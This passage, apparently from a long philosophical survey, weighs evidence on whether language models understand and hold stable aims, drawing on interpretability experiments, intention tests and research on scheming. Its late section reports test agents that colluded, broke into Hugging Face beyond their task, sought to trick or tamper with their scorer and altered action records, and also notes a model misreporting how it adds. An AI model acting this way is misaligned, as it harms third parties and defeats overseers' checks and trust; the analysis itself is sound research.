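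### Concepts, facts and principles

Whether a network with such representations understands anything depends on what understanding is. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its aspects are connected. They distinguish three kinds of understanding and tie each to something that researchers could find in a network:

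- Conceptual understanding connects the different ways in which one thing can appear, such as its names and descriptions.
- State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, for instance that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes.
- Principled understanding connects many facts under a rule, so that the network no longer has to memorise them separately.

Their main example of the first kind is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. A feature is a direction in the space of possible activations, and the further the activations lie along it, the more strongly the network registers a particular thing. This one responds to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, and its strongest responses occur only when the bridge is described or shown. When researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model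 about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. The change was large and unnatural, but its effect was specific to the bridge.

Facts are harder to study, because a model might link two words without representing what connects them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". They found that features for Texas were active while the model produced the answer. When they suppressed these and activated features for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento". So it had apparently worked out the state first and then the capital. They also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin operating at the same time.

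The clearest example of a network learning a principle comes from small networks trained on modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. At first the networks memorised the examples they had seen and failed on new ones. After much more training, they began to answer new ones correctly, a change called grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that their network had learned to place the numbers around a circle and add the angles. On the clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°, which add up to 420°. That is the same position as 60°, where 2 is.

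This network did only modular addition. It shows that training on examples can produce a general method, but it doesn't show that a large model has one for every subject. Beckmann and Queloz argue that a single model uses many kinds of mechanism at once, from copying remembered passages to applying principles. If they are right, the useful question is which mechanism produced a given answer.

### How one model adds

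Claude 3.5 Haiku's method of adding is a good example of such a mixture. When Lindsey and colleagues asked it for 36 + 59, they found two processes running side by side:

| Process | What it combines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rough size | A number near 36 and a number near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | A number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

The first process estimates that the sum is near 92, and the second computes that its last digit is 5. Together they give 95, the right answer. Schools don't teach anything like the first process, but the second uses a memorised table for adding single digits, as most people do.

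Unlike an entry in Block's lookup table, one feature handles every sum of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature active in texts that don't mention addition. In a table of astronomical measurements, for example, one period began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, which made minute 45 a likely end. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model seems to have combined the volume number with a founding date around 1959 to predict the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

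This is good evidence of understanding as an ability, because the model uses the same arithmetic in many unfamiliar settings, including the citation, where it predicted the next token by adding.

But when the researchers asked the model how it had added, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. It had actually used the same features as before to get 95, and they don't carry a 1. It had presumably learned to give this explanation from people's explanations. So a model's fluent account of what it did can be wrong.

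### Planning a rhyme

A poet who wants a line to rhyme usually has to think of the last word before writing the others. A system that considered only the next word could look for a rhyme when it reached the end of the line, but often no rhyme would fit the words it had already written. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line that ended in "grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected to find that the model chose "rabbit" at the last moment.

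They then tested whether those features mattered:

1. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote towards "habit" instead. The change affected words in the middle of the line as well as the last one, because "rabbit" had been making phrases such as "like a" more likely.
2. When they made similar changes at other tokens, the last word stayed the same.
3. When they activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, the new line ended in that word 70% of the time.

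For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model's own line ended in "the peaceful night". With "green" activated, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The new line doesn't rhyme, but it makes sense and leads up to its last word.

The researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or their method missed some plans. They traced the features through a second, more readable model that imitates the first imperfectly, and they say the method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. So the published cases show that a model can plan a rhyme, but not how often models plan. The changes they made to the original model provide the most reliable evidence, since those don't depend on the imitation being perfect.

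Even so, this is the evidence that the joke example lacked. The model represented the ending before writing it, and that representation influenced the words leading up to it.

A planned rhyme is at most a thin kind of intention. It resembles an intention in Bratman's sense in one important way, in that a represented end guides the choice of means. It also lasts for several tokens, since the model can draw on what it computed at the line break while it writes the rest of the line. But Bratman requires intentions to be consistent, and features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, which looks more like representing two options than being committed to one. The plan also needs to last only until the end of the line, and the experiments don't show whether the model would return to it after an interruption.

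It is even further from a communicative intention, which would require the model to represent a reader and what the reader will make of the line. The plan might also belong to a character who is writing a poem rather than to the model, just as a novelist may plan a murderer's next sentence without sharing the murderer's aims.

### Changing an unspoken word

Anthropic later developed a more general way to find out what a model is working with. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal states that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either now or later in the text. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

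J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ ÷ ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the list of activations at layer ℓ for token t, and h_final,t′ is the list at the last layer for the same token or a later one. The ratio measures how much a small change in the first list alters the second. The researchers averaged it over 1,000 texts, so it reflects what the activations tend to make the model say across many passages, not just one. They could then translate the activations at any layer into a ranked list of words.

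They used this method, which they call the Jacobian lens, on the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" was near the top of the list in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although it appears in neither the sentence nor the answer. When they replaced the state for "spider" with the state for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

They repeated this with 50 questions that have an unspoken middle step. The swap produced the answer that matched the new step 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Swapping the middle step worked earlier in the network than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth, so the model seems to use the step before it has the answer. If the state for "spider" simply had a bit of "8" mixed in, both swaps should work at the same depth.

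In another test, the model was going to follow "The soldier marched into the night" with a line ending in "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" inside the model, it wrote "morning light" instead. The word before the rhyme changed too, as in the earlier experiment.

Another test helps show whether a model has a concept or only separate associations between words. The researchers swapped the state for France with the state for China in questions about the country's capital, language and continent. This one swap changed all three answers correctly. There would be no reason to expect this if the model had stored each answer as a separate association with the word "France". But only 76 of 192 swaps involving countries, months, animals and numbers gave the right new answer, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Countries worked best and numbers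 worst. Either the model handles small numbers in some other way, or the method doesn't find the right states for them.

These states play a limited part in producing text. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside it:

- Asked which language the passage was in, the model said French.
- Asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez.
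- Asked to continue the passage, it went on writing fluent Spanish.

When the researchers suppressed the most active of these states, the model's predictions for ordinary text mostly stayed the same, but its accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step fell, almost to zero when they suppressed the states across enough layers. So "predicting the next token" covers at least two different processes in these models. A sceptic can point out that the process responsible for most fluent text needs little of what looks like reasoning, and a defender can reply that the model relies on the other process for harder questions.

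Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's research on its own models, so outside checks are valuable. Anthropic published several responses in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In one, Nanda, who leads research on the insides of language models at Google DeepMind, describes trying to repeat the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller model that anyone can download. He found similar effects in several experiments, including the multilingual ones. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, and he thinks this may be because his team made a mistake or because the model is weaker.

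His results were also less clear on questions with a middle step. To name the capital of the country that makes champagne, for example, a model might go from champagne to France and from France to Paris. Or it might combine a general idea of Frenchness with the idea of a capital city and get Paris without any middle step. Nanda thinks the difference in depth counts against the second explanation for Claude. In Qwen, however, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the middle step, so his experiment doesn't show that Qwen reasons in two steps. He is still persuaded that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results, and that the Jacobian lens gives an imperfect view of it.

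### Predicting orbits without gravity

A network can also predict very well without finding what explains its data. Johannes Kepler worked out in the seventeenth century that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter. The law also applies to tides and falling apples, which Kepler's ellipses don't describe.

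Vafa and colleagues tested whether a transformer would make the same advance. They simulated many solar systems using Newton's laws, recorded the positions of the planets and the sun at regular intervals, and trained the network to predict the next positions. Its predictions were accurate, even for solar systems it had not seen. They then briefly trained it on a small set of examples to predict the force on a planet. A network that had already learned Newtonian mechanics should need only a few examples to predict the other forces correctly.

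The forces the network predicted were badly wrong. When the researchers searched for a formula that fit them, the result looked nothing like Newton's law, and different sets of solar systems gave different formulas. They concluded that the network had learned rules of thumb that worked for predicting orbits and little else.

A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so positions alone give little evidence of that mass. This could explain errors in the overall size of the forces, but not errors in how they vary with distance, or why the network seemed to follow a different law in each set of examples.

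The experiment is one case of a more general test, which Vafa and colleagues call an inductive bias probe. A network's inductive bias is its tendency to extend a few examples in one way and not another. In Othello, different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. So the researchers can label each possible board 0 or 1 at random, train the network further on a few of these labels and see what it predicts for other sequences. They repeat this with many sets of labels and calculate two numbers:

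R = the chance of the same prediction for two sequences that lead to the same board

D = 1 − the chance of the same prediction for two sequences that lead to different boards

A network that bases its predictions on the board should score high on both R, which measures whether it treats identical boards alike, and D, which measures whether it treats different boards differently. A network that always predicts 1 would have an R of 1 but a D of 0. Networks trained on Othello relied more on which moves were legal next than on the board itself, so they tended to treat different boards alike if those boards allowed the same moves.

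This result and the earlier experiments on Othello-GPT could both be right, though they seem to conflict. A network might work out the board in its middle layers and use it to find the legal moves, then keep mainly the legal moves in its later layers, where further training can most easily use them. Its representation of the board would then work well for one task but be unavailable for others. That falls short of the flexible use we expect from somebody who understands the game. The difference also matters in practice, since the networks that did better on these tests also learned new tasks of this kind better.

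It isn't clear how far the result about orbits extends to language models, which learn from textbooks as well as from data and can state Newton's law when asked. It also isn't clear that training on prediction caused the failure. *From Kepler to Newton*, a 2026 follow-up, notes that the force law failed to appear even with a network about the size of GPT-2 and 20 billion tokens of data, so a lack of examples is probably not the reason. The paper investigates the network's inductive biases instead. If a differently designed network recovered the law from the same orbits, we could attribute the failure to the original network's design rather than to prediction in general.

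### Predicting pixels

People also say that video generators only predict what a film would look like. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed et al., 2025) introduced Physics-IQ, a test built from films of 66 real events involving solid objects, liquids, light, heat and magnets. Each program received the beginning of a film, or a single frame, and generated what happened next. The researchers compared the result with the real film, on a scale where 100 is the level of agreement between two real films of the same event. None of the programs they first tested reached a third of that. OpenAI's Sora produced the most realistic-looking videos, but they were not the most accurate.

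A video can therefore look real without behaving correctly, and fluent text may likewise sound right without being right. But a low score can have several causes. A toppled tower of bricks could land in many ways, so a program may generate a possible fall that differs from the one in the film. Films also include cartoons and special effects, so a program that predicts films well should sometimes show a cartoon character hanging in the air before he drops, just as a model that predicts people well should sometimes repeat their mistakes.

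Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about Google's Veo 3 in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*. They gave it tasks that nobody had specifically trained it to do, such as solving a maze by generating a video of the route. It did much better than Veo 2, though it often needed several attempts. Neither paper settles whether these programs represent forces or solid objects internally, because both evaluate only the videos the programs produce. To settle that, researchers would need to intervene inside the programs, as they did in the Othello experiments. They could change a supposed representation of, say, an object's weight and check whether the object then falls or bounces differently.

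### Arguing from failure

Sceptics often use results like these in an argument of the following form:

1. If a system understood a subject, it would be able to deal with new cases.
2. The system fails on a new case.
3. So the system doesn't understand the subject.

The first premise is too strong. In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows about her language, from performance, how she uses that knowledge on a particular occasion. Someone who understands multiplication will probably fail to multiply two eight-digit numbers in her head. We still think she understands it, because she fails for lack of memory and gets the right answer with a pencil and paper.

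Models also have limits of this kind. Gurnee and colleagues found that suppressing the internal states used for reasoning damaged a model's answers to school mathematics problems much more when it had to answer at once than when it could write out the steps. Written steps apparently help the model in roughly the way the pencil helps the person, so a model that fails when it has to answer immediately may still have the method it needs.

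However, the distinction could excuse any failure, so anyone who uses it has to name the obstacle and show that the system succeeds once the obstacle is gone. Lack of memory is a poor explanation of why GPT-4 could decode a cipher with a shift of 3 but not one with a shift of 2, since both need the same number of steps. Similarly, unless somebody finds what prevented the orbit network from using Newton's law, the simplest explanation is that it had not learned the law.

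A failure is also evidence only against the kind of understanding that the task needs. The orbit network couldn't work out forces, but it could predict where the planets would be next, which is knowledge in some sense. Kepler didn't know the law of gravity either, and it would be odd to say that he understood nothing about planets. And because models can use a general method and a shortcut at the same time, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with Dallas, a single answer, right or wrong, doesn't show whether a model has the general method. Researchers can tell only by testing many related cases or by changing the internal states that are supposed to matter.

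### What the representations are about

The evidence is strongest for understanding as an ability. Claude 3.5 Haiku can use the same arithmetic in a sum, a table and a citation, and researchers have found the part of the model that does this. There is also good evidence that some networks have internal models of some subjects, and Othello-GPT's model of the board is the best example. The orbit network shows that such a model needn't develop just because it would explain the data, so each claim that a network has one needs its own evidence.

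It is much less clear that these networks understand what words mean. Even if the Golden Gate Bridge feature meets all five of Goldstein and Levinstein's conditions, it might represent only what people write about the bridge, rather than the bridge itself. Philosophers have a similar problem with toads. Certain cells in a toad's visual system respond to small, dark, moving things, and evolution favoured them because those things were usually flies. The cells could represent flies, or anything small, dark and moving. Both descriptions fit the toad's history, and examining its brain more closely won't settle which is right.

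Pretraining favours an internal state if it helps to predict text. If everybody had always written that the Golden Gate Bridge was in Los Angeles, a model trained on that text would have learned to connect the two, and its loss would have been no higher. This suggests that the model's bridge feature tracks the text, not the bridge itself. A sceptic who thinks that form alone can't provide meaning could therefore accept every experiment on these models without changing their mind.

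But a person who knew the bridge only from those texts would make the same mistake, and on Mandelkern and Linzen's view her words would still refer to the bridge. If the same is true of internal states, a state can be about something even if it was shaped entirely by text. The feature in Claude 3 Sonnet also responds to pictures of the bridge, so words aren't its only connection to the bridge. Whether this is enough for the model to know what "Golden Gate Bridge" means depends on which theory of reference is right. Bender and Koller disagree with Mandelkern and Linzen about that, and no experiment on activations alone could settle it.

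## Whether AI agents have stable aims: evidence from behaviour

A state inside a model could be about the Golden Gate Bridge even if the model wasn't trying to do anything. To find out whether a system has aims, we need to look at what it does. What it writes about its aims is weak evidence, because any model trained on human text can produce "I won't give up until this works". Agents give us better evidence, since we can change their circumstances and see whether their actions change as the supposed aim requires.

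### Four tests

Suppose someone asks an agent to book a restaurant table for four on Friday. If the agent intends to book one, in the sense of a commitment that guides its choice of means and lasts until it succeeds or drops the plan, we should expect the following:

1. If the restaurant's website is down, the agent tries another way, such as sending an email.
2. If the user interrupts with a question about the weather, the agent answers it and returns to the booking.
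3. If the agent finds that somebody has already booked the table, it stops.
4. The agent does much the same if the user writes "Four of us need somewhere to eat on Friday" instead.

In 1890 the psychologist William James used something like the first test to distinguish Romeo from iron filings. If someone puts a card between the filings and a magnet, the filings stay pressed against the card, whereas Romeo, if a wall separates him from Juliet, climbs it or finds another way to her.

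Simple systems can pass some of these tests. A thermostat passes the third because it turns off the heating once the room is warm, even if sunshine warmed it. But when the boiler breaks, the thermostat can't look for another way to warm the room. The more unfamiliar obstacles a system gets round, the harder it is to explain its behaviour with a fixed rule.

Predictors are a harder case because a model that only predicts what a determined person would do could, like the robot burglar, pass all four tests. So the tests can show that something in a system works like an aim, but not whether that aim belongs to the model or to a character.

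### Which effects are intended

The third test helps to identify an aim, because an action usually has many effects and we can find out which of them would make the system stop if it were already assured. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, turn this idea into a definition. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would become just as good for it once that action was guaranteed to bring about the outcome too. In a simplified form, an agent that follows policy π intends the outcomes Y if there is some alternative policy π′ for which

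EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with Y fixed as π would have made it)

and no smaller set of outcomes would do. EU is expected utility, the average value of the results to the agent, weighted by how likely they are.

In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose, with invented figures, that the insurer pays £100,000, the garage is worth £60,000 to Bob, and he doesn't care about the car. His gains are then:

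| | Bob starts the fire | Bob doesn't start the fire |
|---|---|---|
| As things are | £40,000 | £0 |
| The insurer will pay in any case | £40,000 | £100,000 |
| Something will destroy the car in any case | £40,000 | £0 |

Bob intends to get the money, because he would do better to leave the garage alone if the insurer were going to pay anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, since he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. If both the payment and the car's destruction were guaranteed, he would also leave the garage alone, but guaranteeing the payment is enough by itself. The requirement that no smaller set of outcomes would do therefore keeps the car's destruction from counting as intended.

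Intention also depends on what the agent believes. Ward and colleagues describe Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car from nerves and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian, because he didn't know the pedestrian was his uncle.

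We can rarely observe a machine's beliefs and values directly, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version of the definition. An observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system changes its behaviour. They apply this test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. Researchers had trained two programs by rewarding them for getting coins. The first trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the program ignored the coin and carried on to the right-hand end, so getting the coin was not its reason for going there. The second trained with coins in many different places. It no longer headed for the end when the coin was in front of it, so it passed the test for intending to get the coin.

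Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4. They told it that its goal was to make the user say "banana" once, and the user asked what to have for breakfast. GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user's question already included the word "banana", it agreed that a banana was a great choice. When the question mentioned an apple instead, it kept hinting, so it wasn't just reacting to the name of any fruit. GPT-4 therefore passed the test for intending to make the user say "banana". In another version, the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first steered the user towards "monkey", then towards "banana" once the user had said "monkey".

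A further trial shows how the test can give a wrong result. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Its behaviour changed once the outcome was guaranteed, so the definition seems to imply that GPT-4 had intended to teach him to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what the instructions were for until he mentioned C-4, or that the mention made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In a chat, the user can guarantee an outcome only by saying that it is guaranteed, and those words may affect the model for some other reason. One could check this by having the user say instead that he doesn't know how to make C-4. If the model still refused, its refusal would not be evidence either way about whether it had intended to teach him.

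The behavioural test is strictly equivalent to the original definition only for a system that always responds to changes in the best possible way. Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 came close enough for the test to be useful, but concede that it is unclear how well language models fit this description. GPT-4 had trouble with a cipher that shifts letters by two places, which suggests that it could be far from responding in the best possible way. The definition also covers only an agent's reasons for acting as it does, which Ward and colleagues distinguish from intentions for the future, Bratman's starting point. A system could therefore satisfy the definition and forget its aim a minute later.

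### Preferences that change with the question

People's intentions usually reflect preferences that last longer than any one task. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such preferences in language models by describing many possible outcomes and asking the models to choose between them in pairs. They then tried to place all the outcomes on one scale of value, using a formula from the psychology of choice:

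P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is an outcome's average value to the model, σ measures how much that value varies between occasions, and Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal curve. Suppose outcomes A, B and C have average values of 1, 0 and −1, and each σ² is 0.5. The model should choose A over B about 84% of the time, B over C equally often, and A over C about 98% of the time. If its choices are very different from these rates, one scale can't describe them.

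A model might also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which can't be ranked on a single scale. When a model chooses between each pair of three outcomes, two of the eight possible patterns are cycles like this, so a model that chose at random would produce one a quarter of the time. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models produced fewer cycles and made choices that fitted a single scale better. They concluded that models develop value systems as they become more capable.

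A system with stable preferences would give coherent answers, but so would a system that was good at predicting how one particular sort of person would answer. Other research suggests that the answers are less stable than they seem. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that the cultural values models appeared to hold varied a great deal with the format of the questions. The order of the options can also affect the answers. Researchers often ask each question in both orders and average the results, but this makes a model that always picks the first option look the same as one that is indifferent between the two options.

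Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the claim that models have beliefs and desires, and they suggest two replies. One is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own desires. An agent playing chess would want to win and have no interest in a poem written in another conversation. This could explain why desires differ between tasks, but not why a preference would change with the order of two options in the same conversation. The other reply is that the model has one stable desire, such as to please the user, and says different things to satisfy it. That would explain why a model agrees with people who disagree with each other. It wouldn't explain why the answer depends on whether an option is labelled A or B, since users probably don't care about the label.

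People are inconsistent as well. Grzankowski and colleagues mention anchoring, in which a number people happen to see first influences their later estimate, and loss aversion, in which people try harder to avoid a loss than to make an equal gain. We still think people have preferences, but if a trivial change of wording reverses someone's preference on a particular matter, we conclude that it wasn't settled. Someone who chooses a different brand of soap when the shop rearranges its shelves probably doesn't care which brand she buys. If she chose which of her children to save according to who was standing on the left, we would doubt that she understood what she was doing. So the most useful studies would test whether the preferences that seem strong in models stay the same when trivial details change, and whether the models act on them.

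Experiments with games provide some evidence on whether AI agents have stable aims. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a study in which GPT-3 proposed more generous splits if it had previously played the other role. They take this as a sign that models can reason about other players, but it could equally be a sign that the model's preferences depend on the text it has just been given.

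Agents that write software stick to an aim over many more steps. Goldstein and Levinstein are still cautious, because users set these agents' goals, each session usually starts afresh, and the agents' behaviour may come from a mix of training and instructions with no clear order of priority. The first two points are weak evidence against intention. A soldier who follows an order intends to carry it out, and an intention to boil an egg needs to last only a few minutes. The third point is more serious, because if different instructions lead an agent to act in conflicting ways, no single aim may explain what it does.

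### Lessons from ape language

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares research on "scheming", in which an AI system would secretly pursue aims that its developers don't share, with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. Washoe, a chimpanzee who had learned some sign language, signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. She may have invented a name for the swan, or signed for the water and then for the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace at first believed that his chimpanzee, Nim, was forming sentences, but when he studied video recordings, he found that Nim was often repeating signs his teachers had just made.

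Summerfield and colleagues argue that the ape researchers were too ready to see human traits in the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and had no clear theory of what would count as language. They think research on scheming risks repeating these mistakes. A striking line from a model's written reasoning is an anecdote, like Washoe's swan, unless we know how often models write such things and what they write in similar situations where scheming would be pointless. Prompts can also cue the behaviour, as Nim's teachers cued his signs. If researchers tell a model to pursue a goal above all else, they should expect it to write like someone who would.

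These are good reasons to demand better experiments, but they don't show that the systems have no aims. GPT-4's goal in the banana game came from the prompt, but GPT-4 may still have had it. Critics of the ape research rejected only some of its claims. Nim may not have been forming sentences when he signed for an orange, but he plainly wanted the orange. Researchers can also repeat a situation with a model hundreds of times and change one detail, which nobody could do with Nim.

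### What the agents that attacked Hugging Face were after

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody had asked them to. The most detailed public account of their aims is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The investigators had about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. About 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, which OpenAI had meant to prevent, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

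According to The Decoder, OpenAI first reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. METR concluded instead that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could trick it into passing them. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by the Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026), lists learning how to trick or tamper with the scorer as the most common reason agents gave for joining. Others wrote that they wanted solutions to their own tasks or resources that the group could share.

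The agents' behaviour also supports this conclusion. Within hours of making contact, they had found a way to produce the correct answer to any of the tasks without solving it. By the third test above, they should have stopped then if they wanted only correct answers. They carried on because they believed that the scorer would also check how they got the answer and would fail them for cheating. METR understands that OpenAI never set up this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting those answers. A desire to pass and a false belief about the scorer can explain days of unnecessary effort that the actual scoring rules don't explain.

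The agents also seem to do well on the first two tests. They explored several ways of deceiving the scorer, and some switched to another when one stalled. According to OpenAI's report, quoted in Reece (2026), agents rarely "gave up", even when their tasks appeared impossible, and some tried riskier strategies as they reasoned more. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply on 12 July. The agents may have dropped a plan that wasn't working, but many of their runs ended at about the same time, so we can't tell how much of the fall was due to their own decisions.

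Agents that took risks for the others are harder to interpret. Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the rest of the group. An agent that wanted only to pass wouldn't do this. METR thinks the agents were generally inclined to help their peers and believed the group's research would be broadly useful. But many of the volunteers thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway, and agents that recruited them used this as an argument. One researcher also told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. Some may simply have treated requests from other agents as instructions.

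The investigators were more reluctant to conclude that the agents aimed to deceive people. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in altering the records of their actions, but in the cases METR saw, their reasoning about this was always about the automated scorer, not human readers. Greenblatt likewise reports that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

The reliability of these conclusions depends partly on whether the agents' written reasoning is accurate. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it adds was wrong, so an agent's explanation of why it acts could be wrong too. But Haiku gave its explanation after it had answered, whereas these agents wrote their reasoning before they acted, and that reasoning became part of the text that determined their next steps. The reasoning may still leave out something that influenced them.

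The investigators couldn't read most of the records themselves, because many were millions of tokens long. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the incident, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. METR warns that its account of the agents may therefore be too charitable. OpenAI also chose the period that the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators couldn't query the main model involved, which accounted for about 95% of the agents, so they couldn't put it in a slightly different situation and compare the results.

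### The same conduct as role play

Someone who thinks that models only play characters can also explain these events well. Pretraining text contains many stories about hackers, heists and machines that escape from their makers. OpenAI had given the agents a hacking task, which already suggests a character from such stories. Then they came across messages from other agents, and one wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". If a model's predictions draw on a mixture of possible speakers, each message about cheating gives more weight to those who would join in, and so do the agents' own replies. This would help explain why more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined the attack, although they recognised that it was outside their task. It might also explain why they took on roles such as coordinator and recruiter,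 and why they worried so much about getting caught by a check that didn't exist.

This account is weak because the agents' actions had to work on real computers, where a step that sounds right in a story often fails. A defender can answer that a good enough predictor of an expert hacker would predict steps that work, and that reinforcement learning had also rewarded success. But a defender who says this has accepted that a represented goal controlled what the agents did, as one did for the robot burglar. The remaining dispute is whether the agents' pursuit of the goal depends on what would achieve it or on what would suit the character.

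Researchers could test this by putting new agents in a harmless copy of the situation and changing one thing at a time:

| Change | If the agents are after a passing score | If they are continuing a story |
|---|---|---|
| Show them that the scorer accepts any correct answer, however they got it | They submit the answer and stop | Many carry on plotting |
| Replace the other agents' excited messages with a dry list of the same facts | They act much as before | Far fewer join in |
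| Mention that most agents in this position have refused to cheat | They carry on, since this doesn't affect whether cheating works | More of them refuse |

Each change alters the text that the agents read, so researchers would need controls like the one for the C-4 example, such as adding an equally long statement about the scorer that didn't affect whether the agents would pass. They would also need many runs of each version, because a few vivid transcripts would be no better evidence than the story of Washoe and the swan. The results might well be mixed, with some agents stopping as soon as they could pass and others carrying on.

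The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to investigate what "motives" lie behind serious incidents and how training produced those motives. Investigating the main model in this case would require OpenAI's cooperation, because the company has deactivated it and closed it to research. But about 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, so researchers could start with that model.

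## What depends on the answer: danger, trust and blame

The agents in the Hugging Face case broke into the company's systems, and that would still be true if researchers found that they were only continuing a story about hackers. Yet people often say "it's just predicting" because they think something practical follows from it. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski and colleagues list what might follow. If models only predicted tokens, it would be hard to see how they could threaten our existence or how we could blame them for biased outputs, and they would seem no more than a clever gimmick.

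### No goals, no danger

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that prediction alone is not dangerous. The book defines intelligence as predicting and steering the world. The reviewer objects that this definition makes every intelligent system a world-shaping agent, although one ability often exists without the other. An economist can understand a market without directing it, and Google Maps can predict a traffic jam without being able to clear it. Steering also requires feedback, memory, a means of acting and persistent goals. The reviewer thinks language models have no goals and cannot act in the world.

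The reviewer's point about the definition is fair, since showing that a system predicts well doesn't show that it will pursue anything. But the reviewer's list closely matches what developers add when they turn a model into an agent. Running in a loop gives the model feedback, the text so far serves as a memory, and tools let it act. The remaining item on the list is persistent goals. The reviewer says that the parts of an agent that set goals, plan and execute use traditional techniques that engineers can interpret, so they are "crafted, not grown".

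This doesn't fit agents in which the model does the planning and the surrounding program only passes commands and results back and forth. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) describes an experiment in which such an agent had to build a small web server with a login system. In each of 50 trials, the environment produced faults such as missing software, refused permissions and corrupted settings. The agent hardly ever just repeated a failed command. It succeeded most often when the faults were most severe, apparently because small repairs wouldn't work and it had to start again another way, for instance in a different programming language. It sometimes gave up, but it never swapped the task for an easier one.

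One programming task is a narrow test, and the agent got its goal from the prompt. An AI system, Claude Code, also designed and ran the experiment and was the first to evaluate the results, with little human direction. Still, probably no one had written all those alternative plans into the surrounding program.

The reviewer also argues that even a very capable AI would have to deal with markets, societies and ecosystems that react to what it does and that nobody can predict well. This is a reason to doubt that such a system could control everything. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that the system could cause smaller disasters, and it has nothing to do with whether the system has goals.

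### The same risk in other words

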